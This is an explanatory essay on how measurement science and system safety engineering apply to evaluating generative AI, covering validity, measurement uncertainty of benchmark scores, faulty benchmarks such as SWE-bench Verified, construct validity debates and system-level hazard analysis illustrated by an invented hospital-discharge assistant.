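# Measurement science and system safety engineering applied to generative AI

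## What the two disciplines do and the terms they use

Measurement science is the study of how people assign values to the properties of things and how far they can trust those values. System safety engineering is the branch of engineering concerned with how a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it, could cause harm, and how to prevent that harm. Both are older than generative AI. Measurement science developed around lengths, weights and, later, mental abilities, while system safety engineering developed around military equipment, aircraft and power stations.

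Researchers now apply both disciplines to generative AI. A generative AI model is a trained network that produces text, images, code or actions. It is one component of a generative AI system, which also includes the model's instructions, its tools and filters, the interface, the users, and the organisations that run the system. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws on both disciplines and explains that they are awkward to apply to these systems because developers deliberately leave the systems' uses open and the same input can produce different outputs.

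The two disciplines developed largely separately. They share some vocabulary, but psychologists and engineers mean different things by "reliability", so the terms need careful definition.

### Metrology

Measurement science has two traditions. The older one, metrology, deals mostly with physical and chemical quantities. States gave it an international basis when they signed the Metre Convention in 1875 (EURAMET, *Metrology in Short*, 2025). According to Perrier's *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), metrologists developed the standard units by relying on axioms, such as that lengths can be added, and backing them with repeated calibration and shared standards.

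A measurement begins with a measurand, the quantity that someone intends to measure. Specifying it includes stating relevant conditions, such as temperature. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology publishes the field's standard vocabulary (JCGM, 2012), which gives the example of a steel rod whose length at 20 °C is the measurand. In a room at 23 °C, the rod is longer by roughly 0.035 mm per metre, so even a careful reading needs correcting to give the length at 20 °C.

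Calibration ties an instrument's readings to known values. Suppose a shop scale shows 1.020 kg under a 1.000 kg standard weight and 2.040 kg under a 2.000 kg one. The first step is to establish from these comparisons that the scale reads 2% high. The second is to use that relation to correct other readings, so a bag that reads 1.530 kg has a mass of 1.500 kg. The standard weight must itself be calibrated against a better weight, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram. Metrologists call a result traceable when they can document an unbroken chain of such calibrations. Every link adds some uncertainty, and JCGM warns that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its intended use.

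ISO's *GUM introduction* explains uncertainty with a ruler. Two people who use it to measure the same product on different days will probably get different results, perhaps because the room has warmed up or one of them has worse eyesight. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) defines measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement, and it treats a value together with its uncertainty as the usual form of a result. When two independent sources of uncertainty add directly into a result, metrologists combine their standard deviations as u = √(u₁² + u₂²), so 3 g from the scale and 4 g from draughts in the room give 5 g. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the random part of the uncertainty, but repetition alone neither reduces nor reveals a systematic error such as the scale's constant 2 per cent.

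Better instruments cannot remove all uncertainty. A definition contains only a finite amount of detail, so several values may fit it equally well. JCGM calls the resulting minimum uncertainty "definitional uncertainty". For example, a person's height has no single value to the millimetre if the definition doesn't specify posture or time of day. Definitional uncertainty increases as the definition gets vaguer, so it is a bigger concern for a property such as harmfulness than for the length of a rod.

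Metrologists also limit what they call measurement. JCGM excludes nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample or a two-letter country code. Labelling a single chatbot answer "harmful" or "harmless" would therefore seem not to be measurement, but counting harmful answers would be, because the definition includes counting. JCGM is revising its treatment of nominal properties, and JCGM (2023), a draft of the next edition, has a chapter on them and their "examination".

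### Psychometrics and social measurement

Psychologists in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries wanted to measure properties that no instrument can measure directly, such as intelligence or extraversion. They inferred these properties from indicators, such as answers to test items or behaviour that an observer could record. An abstract property of this kind is called a construct. Perrier treats much of what people want to know about AI, including its capability and potential risk, as constructs too.

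A four-level framework for measuring generative AI now separates two steps between a construct and a score. Systematisation turns a broad, contested concept into an explicit definition. Operationalisation builds the tasks, scoring rules and procedures that measure the concept as defined. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as an example of a benchmark, a standard set of test items for AI models. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer.

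Someone could accept every GSM8K score and still doubt that word problems of this sort capture mathematical reasoning. That is a doubt about validity, the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation and use that people make of a measurement. The evidence comes in several forms. For a written test of driving knowledge they would look like this:

- Content validity: the questions cover all the important parts of the construct, night driving and motorways as well as parking.
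- Convergent validity: the scores agree with scores from other tests of driving knowledge.
- Discriminant validity: the scores do not simply track something else, such as reading speed.
- Predictive validity: the scores forecast later outcomes, such as crashes in the first year on the road.
- External validity: the findings hold beyond the people and conditions of the original study, for instance in another country.

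A test's validity depends on what its results are used to conclude. The driving test might be good evidence of what learners know but poor evidence of how they behave when they are late for work. Metrologists have a close counterpart in validation. JCGM's definition ties the requirements on a procedure to an intended use, so a laboratory that measures nitrogen in water needs to validate its procedure again before using it on human serum.

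### System safety engineering

Safety engineering became a discipline around the Second World War. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), military operators recognised at that time that losses and accidents often came from avoidable flaws in the technology's design and in human factors, the fit between machines and the people who use them.

The traditional methods start from components. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), engineers list the functions of a component or the steps of a process, then ask how each could go wrong, with what effect and from what cause. They score severity, likelihood of occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. A failure with scores of 8, 3 and 5 gets 120 and takes priority over one that gets 60. By the usual convention, a high detection score means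 that the failure is hard to catch. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in reverse, which would give hard-to-catch failures a lower priority. A measurement scientist would also object to multiplying the scores, because they are ranks, and a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice a severity of 4.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, starting from one unwanted event and tracing back through the failures that could cause it. Engineers use AND where several failures must occur together and OR where any one is enough. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, give a chain of events for an exploding tank: moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure ruptures it, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers could intervene at each link, for example by using thicker metal or putting a barrier around the tank. If they also know the probability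 of each failure, they can calculate the probability of a combination. Two independent failures that each have a one in a thousand chance of occurring have a one in a million chance of occurring together.

That sum relies heavily on the failures being independent. Leveson and Thomas describe a lithium-ion aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it, so the valves could not open. An analyst who considered the battery and the smoke system separately would have missed this connection.

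The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that surprises of this kind were unavoidable in some technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he attributed them to a combination of interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and tight coupling, where a disturbance spreads faster than anyone can step in. He argued that an occasional serious accident is a normal product of the design of systems with both features, and that extra safety devices may not help because they add interactions of their own. He concluded that society should give up a few technologies, including nuclear power.

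Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes the interactions just as seriously but treats them as something engineers can control. In her accident model, STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. Safety is an emergent property, which means it arises from how the parts fit together, and a controller keeps it within bounds by acting on the system and monitoring the feedback. The handbook gives the example of air traffic control. Without it, the airlines might all try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so controllers impose a separation that no airline could secure alone. "Control" here includes interlocks and backup parts, but also maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and the courts. Analysts use the matching method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to work down from unacceptable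 outcomes to the control actions that could cause them.

Leveson and Thomas use "loss" for any outcome that stakeholders will not accept, which can include a leak of sensitive information or a failed mission as well as death and injury. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Designers have more control over hazards than over losses. For example, whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close people live. Engineers have some control over the release but none over the wind, so the release is the hazard, even when the wind is blowing out to sea.

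The meaning of "risk" is less settled. Engineers commonly define it by combining the likelihood of a loss with its severity, much as FMEA does for failures. STPA does not focus on likelihood, and Rismani and colleagues found no agreed definition of "risk", "harm" or "failure" in the machine learning literature. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, which killed 167 people.

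### The two meanings of reliability

To a measurement scientist, reliability means how consistent scores are when someone repeats a measurement. In classical test theory, the textbook model in psychometrics, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E. Measurement reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences, var(T)/var(X). If true differences contribute a variance of 80 and errors contribute 20, measurement reliability is 0.8. A measurement can be highly reliable without being valid, as with a shop scale that consistently overstates every weight by 2 per cent.

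In engineering, reliability is a property of a component or system: how consistently it performs its specified function. Engineers often express it as the probability of doing so for a stated period. They usually calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts. For example, if a system has ten independent parts that must all work, and each has a reliability of 0.99, the system's reliability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

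Traditional hazard analysis treats a figure of this kind as a measure of safety, which Leveson and Thomas dispute. One of their examples is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Sensors on its landing legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines at once. The lander sent no data on its way down, but investigators concluded that the sensors had most probably given false signals when the legs unfolded, and that the software had registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers could have expected the false signals, but the software requirements did not account for them. If the investigators were right, the system was unsafe and the mission was lost even though the parts were reliable in the engineering sense.

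An incident on the car ferries of coastal Washington state comes close to the opposite case. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks. The system was unreliable as transport that day. Leveson and Thomas mention no injuries, and if injury is the loss that matters, the system was safe. That judgment would change if loss of transport also counted, as it might well for islanders who need the ferry to reach a hospital.

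### What each discipline produces

A measurement produces a value with an uncertainty, for a stated purpose. JCGM describes it as an estimate meant to support a decision, and that decision determines how much uncertainty is tolerable. An uncertainty of ±5 g is acceptable for a bag of flour but far too large for a dose of morphine.

A hazard analysis produces constraints and the means of enforcing them. Engineers derive the first constraints by restating each hazard as a requirement to avoid it. The hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes a requirement that aircraft keep the minimum separation. A second constraint requires that, if aircraft do get too close, someone or something must detect the violation and prevent a collision. The engineers then have to find a radar, a procedure or a person to enforce each constraint. This kind of analysis can be complete without any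 probabilities, but it still needs measurement, because enforcing a minimum distance requires knowing how far apart the aircraft are and how wrong that reading might be. A controller must also act on the reading, because accurate measurement alone doesn't keep aircraft apart.

### An illustrative case: the hospital-discharge assistant

An invented example applies these terms to generative AI. A hospital gives patients a text assistant, built on an outside developer's model, to use after they go home. The hospital's digital team instructed it to answer questions about medicines, wound care and appointments from the patient's discharge summary, never change a dose, and send anyone with warning signs to the nurse line. The users are patients and their relatives, some of whom are in pain or reading in a second language. Doctors write the discharge summaries, often in a hurry, and nurses answer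 the line. The hospital decides how many nurses to put on duty, whether to accept a new version of the model, and who reads the complaints.

If the assistant answers 91 per cent of a set of test questions correctly and scores nearly the same when the test is repeated, the test has good measurement reliability. If the assistant is available day and night and sticks closely to the discharge summary, as its specification requires, it has good engineering reliability. Even with both kinds of reliability, the assistant could pass on, word for word, a dose that a doctor mistyped in the summary.

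A measurement scientist would first ask what property the hospital wants to measure and what decision the measurement will inform. "Gives safe advice" might mean that answers agree with the discharge summary, that a pharmacist rates them as harmless, or that patients with warning signs end up on the nurse line. An assistant could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an answer that repeats the mistyped dose would agree with the discharge summary, but a pharmacist would not rate it as harmless.

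A safety engineer would first ask which losses the patients, the clinicians and the hospital refuse to accept, and which states of the whole service could lead to those losses. One such state is a patient at home with chest pain whom no clinician knows about. The assistant might cause it by answering a question about indigestion. A nurse line that nobody staffs after ten at night would also cause it, even if the assistant had given the patient the right number.

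## The view that evaluating generative AI is a problem of measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), researchers at Microsoft Research, the University of Michigan and Stanford, make the fullest argument for treating the evaluation of generative AI as a measurement problem. *Position* starts from the decisions that depend on evaluations, such as whether to use a system for a particular purpose or redesign it. People making these decisions need to know what the system can do, how it behaves and how it affects people. With generative AI, that often means measuring constructs whose meaning people dispute, such as mathematical reasoning or the stereotyping of social groups.

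Social scientists have been measuring things of this kind, including ideology, democracy and media bias, for more than fifty years. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers should borrow the process social scientists follow, and not simply their tests. Before using a competency test designed for people, researchers would have to work out what it measures when a model takes it.

They argue that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only loosely, so their crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, for example about whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts. Someone who reads a model's score can't tell which of those ideas it reflects. The people being stereotyped also have little chance to object, because the important choices are hidden in annotation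 guidelines and code.

### The four levels

The remedy that Wallach and colleagues propose is a variant of a framework that two political scientists, Robert Adcock and David Collier, published in 2001. It has four levels, which they illustrate by measuring how much demeaning text a chatbot produces:

- The background concept is everything that people might mean by text that demeans a social group.
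- The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the concept to things an observer can find. It might cover only women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and count particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease.
- The measurement instruments are the means of doing the counting: the annotators, their guidelines and training, and the rule that adds up their counts.
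- The measurements are the resulting numbers.

Separating the levels lets people argue about one thing at a time. In the chatbot example, people with disabilities might object that the definition leaves out calling them "inspirational", which they find demeaning. They can do this without reading any code. An auditor might separately discover a bug that drops one of the patterns from the total. Fixing the bug would not resolve the objection to the definition.

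Wallach and colleagues then ask for several kinds of evidence at both levels of debate, including the content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity that psychologists look for. They add hypothesis validity, which is whether the measurements confirm something already known, for instance that demeaning text is a common source of complaints. They also include consequential validity, which concerns the effects of the measurement. For example, if a company uses the scores to suppress demeaning text, the filter might also block a disabled user who wants help writing about her own experiences.

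This matters for capabilities as well as harms, and mathematical reasoning is an example. The developers of the MATH benchmark had "problem-solving abilities" in mind, while those of FrontierMath were interested in what AI could contribute to mathematical research. A model could improve on one without improving much on the other. Wallach and colleagues also point to evidence that some scores for numerical reasoning correlate with how often particular numbers appear in the training data. Reasoning ability shouldn't depend on that frequency, so the correlation is a failure of discriminant validity.

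The framework does not specify how much evidence makes an instrument "sufficiently valid". Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can answer this definitively, and say only that the standard should be higher when the stakes are higher. A developer could therefore complete every step and still disagree with a regulator about whether the result is good enough.

### Contexts and metrics

After defining a concept, evaluators must still decide where to look for it and how to express the result. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) describe every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. They argue that evaluators should define and operationalise all four elements as carefully as Adcock and Collier treat the concept.

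Their example is a company that wants to know how common stereotyping is in the answers of a conversational search engine. Its red team, a group that deliberately tries to provoke bad behaviour, has already found some. If the company calculates the percentage of stereotyping answers in the red team's conversations, it will vastly overestimate what ordinary users see. This is true even if the annotators label every answer correctly, because the sample comes from the wrong population. The choice of instance also matters, because an answer that looks harmless alone can turn out to be a stereotype when the annotator reads it with the question.

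Chouldechova and colleagues recommend first stating the target amount, such as the percentage of all answers in ordinary use that contain a stereotype, and then choosing a statistical method to estimate it from the sample. This lets evaluators correct for an unrepresentative sample and report the uncertainty of the result. The target is harder to estimate for a system that has no users yet. Evaluators can't just replay questions from another chatbot's logs, because what people type depends on the answers they have already received.

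### Harmful advice from the hospital-discharge assistant

The invented hospital assistant illustrates these levels. Suppose the hospital has to choose between its current model and a new version, and wants the one that gives less harmful advice. The background concept, harmful advice, is broad. A pharmacist might think of wrong doses, a nurse of patients who should have come in sooner, and a patient of being frightened for no reason.

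The hospital could reasonably choose either of two definitions. Definition A counts only bad instructions, while definition B also counts a failure to send someone with warning signs to the nurse line. The numbers below are illustrative and cover 1,000 patient messages that both models answered. No answer fails in both ways.

| Level | Definition A | Definition B |
|---|---|---|
| Systematised concept | The answer contains an instruction that could injure a patient who follows it | The answer contains such an instruction, or doesn't send a patient with warning signs to the nurse line |
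| Instrument | A pharmacist checks each answer against what the doctor meant to prescribe | The pharmacist does the same, and a nurse checks each patient's message for warning signs |
| Measurement, current model | 30 harmful answers | 40 harmful answers |
| Measurement, new version | 10 harmful answers | 70 harmful answers |

The new version gives less information, so it makes fewer mistakes about medicines, but it fails to refer 60 patients who need a nurse, compared with 10 for the current model. It is three times as good under definition A and nearly twice as bad under definition B. Neither the pharmacist nor the nurse has made an error, and a larger test wouldn't settle the matter. The hospital has to decide what it means by harm, and patients and nurses can contribute to that decision without knowing anything about language models.

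The definitions also require different instances. Applying definition A requires the answer and the correct prescription, while applying definition B requires the patient's own words. If the population is all messages that patients send in their first two weeks at home, a sample from weekday mornings would miss messages sent at 3 am.

The choice of amount can change how serious the problem looks. Under definition B, 4 per cent of the current model's answers are harmful. If each patient asks ten questions and harmful answers occur independently, the share of patients who get at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about a third. Harmful answers probably cluster among patients with complicated conditions, which would make the real share lower, but the hospital would have to measure it.

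### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to find out how far AI researchers already follow such practices. They used keywords to narrow 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 down to 2,189. A language model then screened out clearly irrelevant articles, and 29 expert reviewers read the rest and selected 445 benchmarks.

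Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined what they were trying to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, either because the phenomenon has many possible definitions or because it has no clear one, so only about 41% of the benchmarks came with a widely agreed definition. Giving no definition is a clearer problem than giving a contested one, which isn't necessarily a fault. People are unlikely ever to agree completely about harmlessness, for example, and a developer who clearly states one version of it has done what Wallach and colleagues ask.

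The sampling was often weak. Developers took all their test items from easily available data in 12.3% of cases, and some of them in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

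The review is itself a measurement, and its reliability was moderate. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 of the articles, and Bean and colleagues report a mean kappa of .524 over 30 questions. Kappa measures agreement between reviewers beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The version they used takes chance agreement to be one divided by the number of possible answers, so for a yes-or-no question, a kappa of .524 would mean that the reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time.

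That average doesn't show how well they agreed on any particular question. It is presumably easier to agree on whether an article contains error bars than on whether a definition is contested, so the 16.0% is probably more reliable than the 47.8%. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, and anything since 2024, though the general picture hasn't obviously changed since then. In its 2026 draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, said that consistent practices to support valid evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". NIST also notes that claims about a capability often don't match what the benchmark measures.

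### The uncertainty of a score

The missing error bars can make a large difference. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *GPQA Diamond*, a documentation page from the AI developer Liquid AI. Suppose a model answers each question once and gets 80% right. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 0.028. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 5.6 percentage points either way, from 74.4% to 85.6%, so another model that scored 83% might well be no better.

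This calculation assumes that the 198 questions are independent random draws from a much larger population of similar questions. But experts wrote them, and there is no list of all possible graduate science questions to draw from. If several questions test the same piece of knowledge, the true uncertainty is greater than 5.6 points. A hospital also can't use the interval to estimate how the model would answer patients, because their questions come from a different population.

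The uncertainty is smaller than 5.6 points if the evaluator asks a narrower question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report known as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions that resemble them. The choice of questions causes no uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, because the evaluator wants to know only about those questions. The remaining uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency when it answers the same question again.

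An illustration shows how the two targets respond to repetition. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose that 0.12 of this comes from some questions being harder than others and 0.04 from the model's inconsistency. With n questions and k attempts at each, the variance of the average score is:

- for benchmark accuracy, 0.04/(nk)
- for generalised accuracy, 0.12/n + 0.04/(nk)

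With one attempt at each of 198 questions, the 95% interval is plus or minus 2.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 5.6 for generalised accuracy. With five attempts, the intervals shrink to 1.2 and 5.0. Even with unlimited attempts, the interval for generalised accuracy would be 4.8 points, because the number of questions would not change. An evaluator who treated five attempts at each question as 990 independent questions would calculate an interval of 2.5 points, which is far too narrow for generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, mentions that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

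Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b, and the probability p of a right answer follows from the difference:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

If θ is 2.0 and b is 0.6, the difference is 1.4 and p is about 0.80. On a question of difficulty 2.0, the same model would be right half the time. The statistician estimates the abilities and difficulties from all the answers together and treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider distribution. Averaging p over that distribution gives an estimate of generalised accuracy.

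Keller and colleagues tried this method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. Its accuracy estimates were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two parts of a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, reading small tables and spotting invalid logic. NIST reports that the models were more consistent when they repeated a question about tables, while their scores on the logic questions varied less from one question to the next. That difference, which the two averages do not show, might matter to a user who plans to ask each question only once.

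In GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates of how hard the questions were for models. NIST suggests that people and models may find different things difficult, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the distribution of difficulties, some of which evaluators can check against the data. A hospital with a single assistant also lacks 22 models to compare. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) addresses that situation by applying related methods to repeated runs of one fixed system. On one task set, its estimates from five trials per task closely tracked those from 80.

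### Faulty instruments

None of these intervals allows for a systematic error in the test itself, like the shop scale's constant 2 per cent.

SWE-bench Verified became the best-known case in 2026. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model changes the code to fix a problem, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. The benchmark is called "Verified" because human reviewers checked the problems before its release. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

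The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked out the problems where faults were most likely. But it found about 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. Bad tests lower the score of a model that writes good code, while exposure in training raises the score of a model that remembers the answer. Unlike the scale's error, these faults have no simple correction, because their effects vary from model to model. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" that September.

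One way to prevent test questions from leaking is to keep them secret. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy reduces the risk of memorised answers, but it doesn't fix a test that marks correct answers wrong, and it makes faults harder for outsiders to find.

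Replacing a benchmark also makes it harder to compare old scores with new ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the product of a model, a test version and a procedure at a particular date, and lists SWE-bench among the instruments with recorded changes or faults. It also examines results from the research organisation METR, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and seven models have results on both versions. Plotting the new results against the old on a logarithmic scale, Costa estimated a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). If that is right, a doubling on the old version corresponds to multiplying by about 2.3 on the new one, so a trend joining the two would look steeper after the revision even if the models were improving at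 the same rate. Seven models are too few to be sure, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31.

AI evaluators have no reference like the standard kilogram for calibrating the old and new versions of a test, but they could run the same set of models on both before retiring the old one.

### Disagreements about what a capability is

Researchers who agree that evaluation is a measurement problem still disagree about how to infer a capability such as reasoning from test scores. One approach, which psychologists developed for human intelligence, is to look for groups of tests on which the same models tend to do well. Researchers can then explain these patterns with a few hidden, or latent, factors and interpret each factor as a capability.

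In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) applied this to results on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. Models that did well on one part generally did well on others, with an average correlation of 0.64. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. This factor resembles general intelligence, but it also correlated with the number of parameters in each model, a rough measure of its size. Kearns concludes that the method had treated size as a capability. He proposes a structured model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. In his results, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

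The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Size accounted for less than half of the variation in the dominant factor (R² = 0.474). Unlike the standard model, the structured model also put the scores on a logistic scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. When Kearns changed only the scale and left size out, he got almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split mainly because of the rescaling. His model predicted scores on unseen tests with a lower average error than an existing method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). If larger models are more capable, a factor that follows size could still be measuring capability.

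The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) that a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations to tasks and other capabilities, and that researchers should write this network down before they build any tests. He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a sequence of numbers. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers would then check whether models' scores follow this pattern.

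Freiesleben prefers this to a causal account of validity, defended by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, on which a test is valid only if the property exists and causes the scores. That account may be plausible for people, who share the same kind of brain. In language models, however, Freiesleben notes that researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as addition, and nothing that clearly corresponds to reasoning. He also finds the account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane incomplete. They treat validity as whether evidence supports how people use a score, which he thinks leaves too vague what the score measures.

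Networks are hard to interpret when the scores don't fit them. Some studies suggest that language models are very good at reasoning but poor at working memory, contrary to the human pattern. Either the tests are bad or the theory doesn't suit language models, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would often suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is immature. That is a reasonable start, but researchers who keep doing it could go on revising tests until models appear to have human minds. Kearns's data raise a more practical problem. Even the least similar tests in his collection were positively correlated, and the average correlation was still 0.48 after he allowed for size. If nearly all scores rise together, researchers may struggle to find the unrelated capabilities that Freiesleben's check requires.

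Perrier asks a more basic question, whether numbers are appropriate at all. One of the foundations he proposes is the representational theory of measurement, under which a scale is meaningful only if relations among the numbers match relations among the things measured. For capability, this means that if model X is at least as capable as Y, and Y is at least as capable as Z, then X must be at least as capable as Z. This can easily fail. Suppose the models rank, from best to worst, X, Y, Z on algebra, Y, Z, X on coding and Z, X, Y on translation. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two of the three tasks, so giving each model a single number can't represent which is more capable on most tasks. Perrier would combine such formal checks with metrology for physical quantities, such as computing power, and psychometrics for behaviour. So far he only outlines this research programme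 and doesn't use it to measure a model.

There are also doubts about the statistics. The formula above, with ability and difficulty, is a simple case of item response theory, which examination boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Costa cites simulations by Jiang and colleagues (2026) in which estimates for questions and rankings of models became unstable when the sample of models was small, clustered or far from a normal distribution. An examination board may have thousands of candidates, but AI evaluators often have a few dozen models, many of them closely related because one company developed them from the same base. The doubt applies more to detailed claims about individual questions or close rankings than to a model's average score.

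How much these disagreements matter depends on the claim. Someone who says a model can reason needs a theory of reasoning, or at least a good explanation of why different tests agree. The hospital needs much less to find out how often its assistant contradicts the correct prescription. It has to define a contradiction, find people who can recognise one and sample the right messages. Its main difficulty would be choosing between definitions A and B, and a factor model wouldn't help with that.

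### Whether valid measurement helps to control harm

The hospital could do all of this perfectly without making its patients any safer. Wallach and colleagues accept the general point, writing that the social sciences have repeatedly shown that understanding a problem better doesn't automatically lead to better policy. Chouldechova and colleagues go further and say that their framework gives no guidance on which decisions the results should inform.

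The best reply is that people who try to control a system without valid measurements may make it worse. Perrier calls measurement "the flip side of control", and the hospital example supports this. If the hospital used definition A, it would install the new version because bad instructions had fallen. For every 1,000 messages, the assistant would then fail to refer 60 patients with warning signs instead of 10. With definition B, the hospital would keep the current model or ask the developer to fix the new one. The managers are equally conscientious in both cases, so the difference to patients comes entirely from what they measured.

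This reply doesn't cover every kind of control. Engineers could block any message that changes a dose without knowing how often the model would have sent one. Even a perfect measurement of the assistant's answers wouldn't reveal that nobody staffs the nurse line after ten at night. Supporters of the measurement view could answer that the hospital should measure that too, for instance as the percentage of patients with warning signs who speak to a clinician within half an hour. Their framework allows this because it doesn't restrict measurement to text. But someone first has to realise that the nurse line matters, and Chouldechova and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover how to decide what to measure. A safety engineer who started from the patient with chest pain would be more likely to consider the nurse line.

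## The view that safety belongs to the whole system and not to the model

Some engineers and social scientists accept that evaluators can measure a model well, but deny that these measurements can show whether its users are safe. They build on STAMP, Leveson's account of accidents as the result of inadequate control. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds lessons from the organisations behind well-known disasters. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another.

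### Why working parts can make an unsafe system

Engineers often study a complicated system by taking it apart. They can find an aircraft's weight, for example, by weighing its pieces separately and adding up the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this method works only when the parts behave the same alone as they do together, don't affect one another through feedback loops, and interact in ways that engineers can examine two parts at a time. These conditions often don't hold for safety, especially when software connects the parts.

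In one example, a Navy pilot ferrying missiles carried out a planned test. As instructed, he aimed at the aircraft in front of him and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software, working as designed, fired a live missile instead.

Dobbe gives an example closer to AI. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the car's driver died. American accident investigators found that both drivers had made errors, that Tesla had not designed the automation to identify a lorry crossing its path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The automation would presumably have passed a test of whether it met its specification. Dobbe suggests that the designers should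 either make the vision system detect such predictable situations or restrict it to situations where its errors can't create a hazard.

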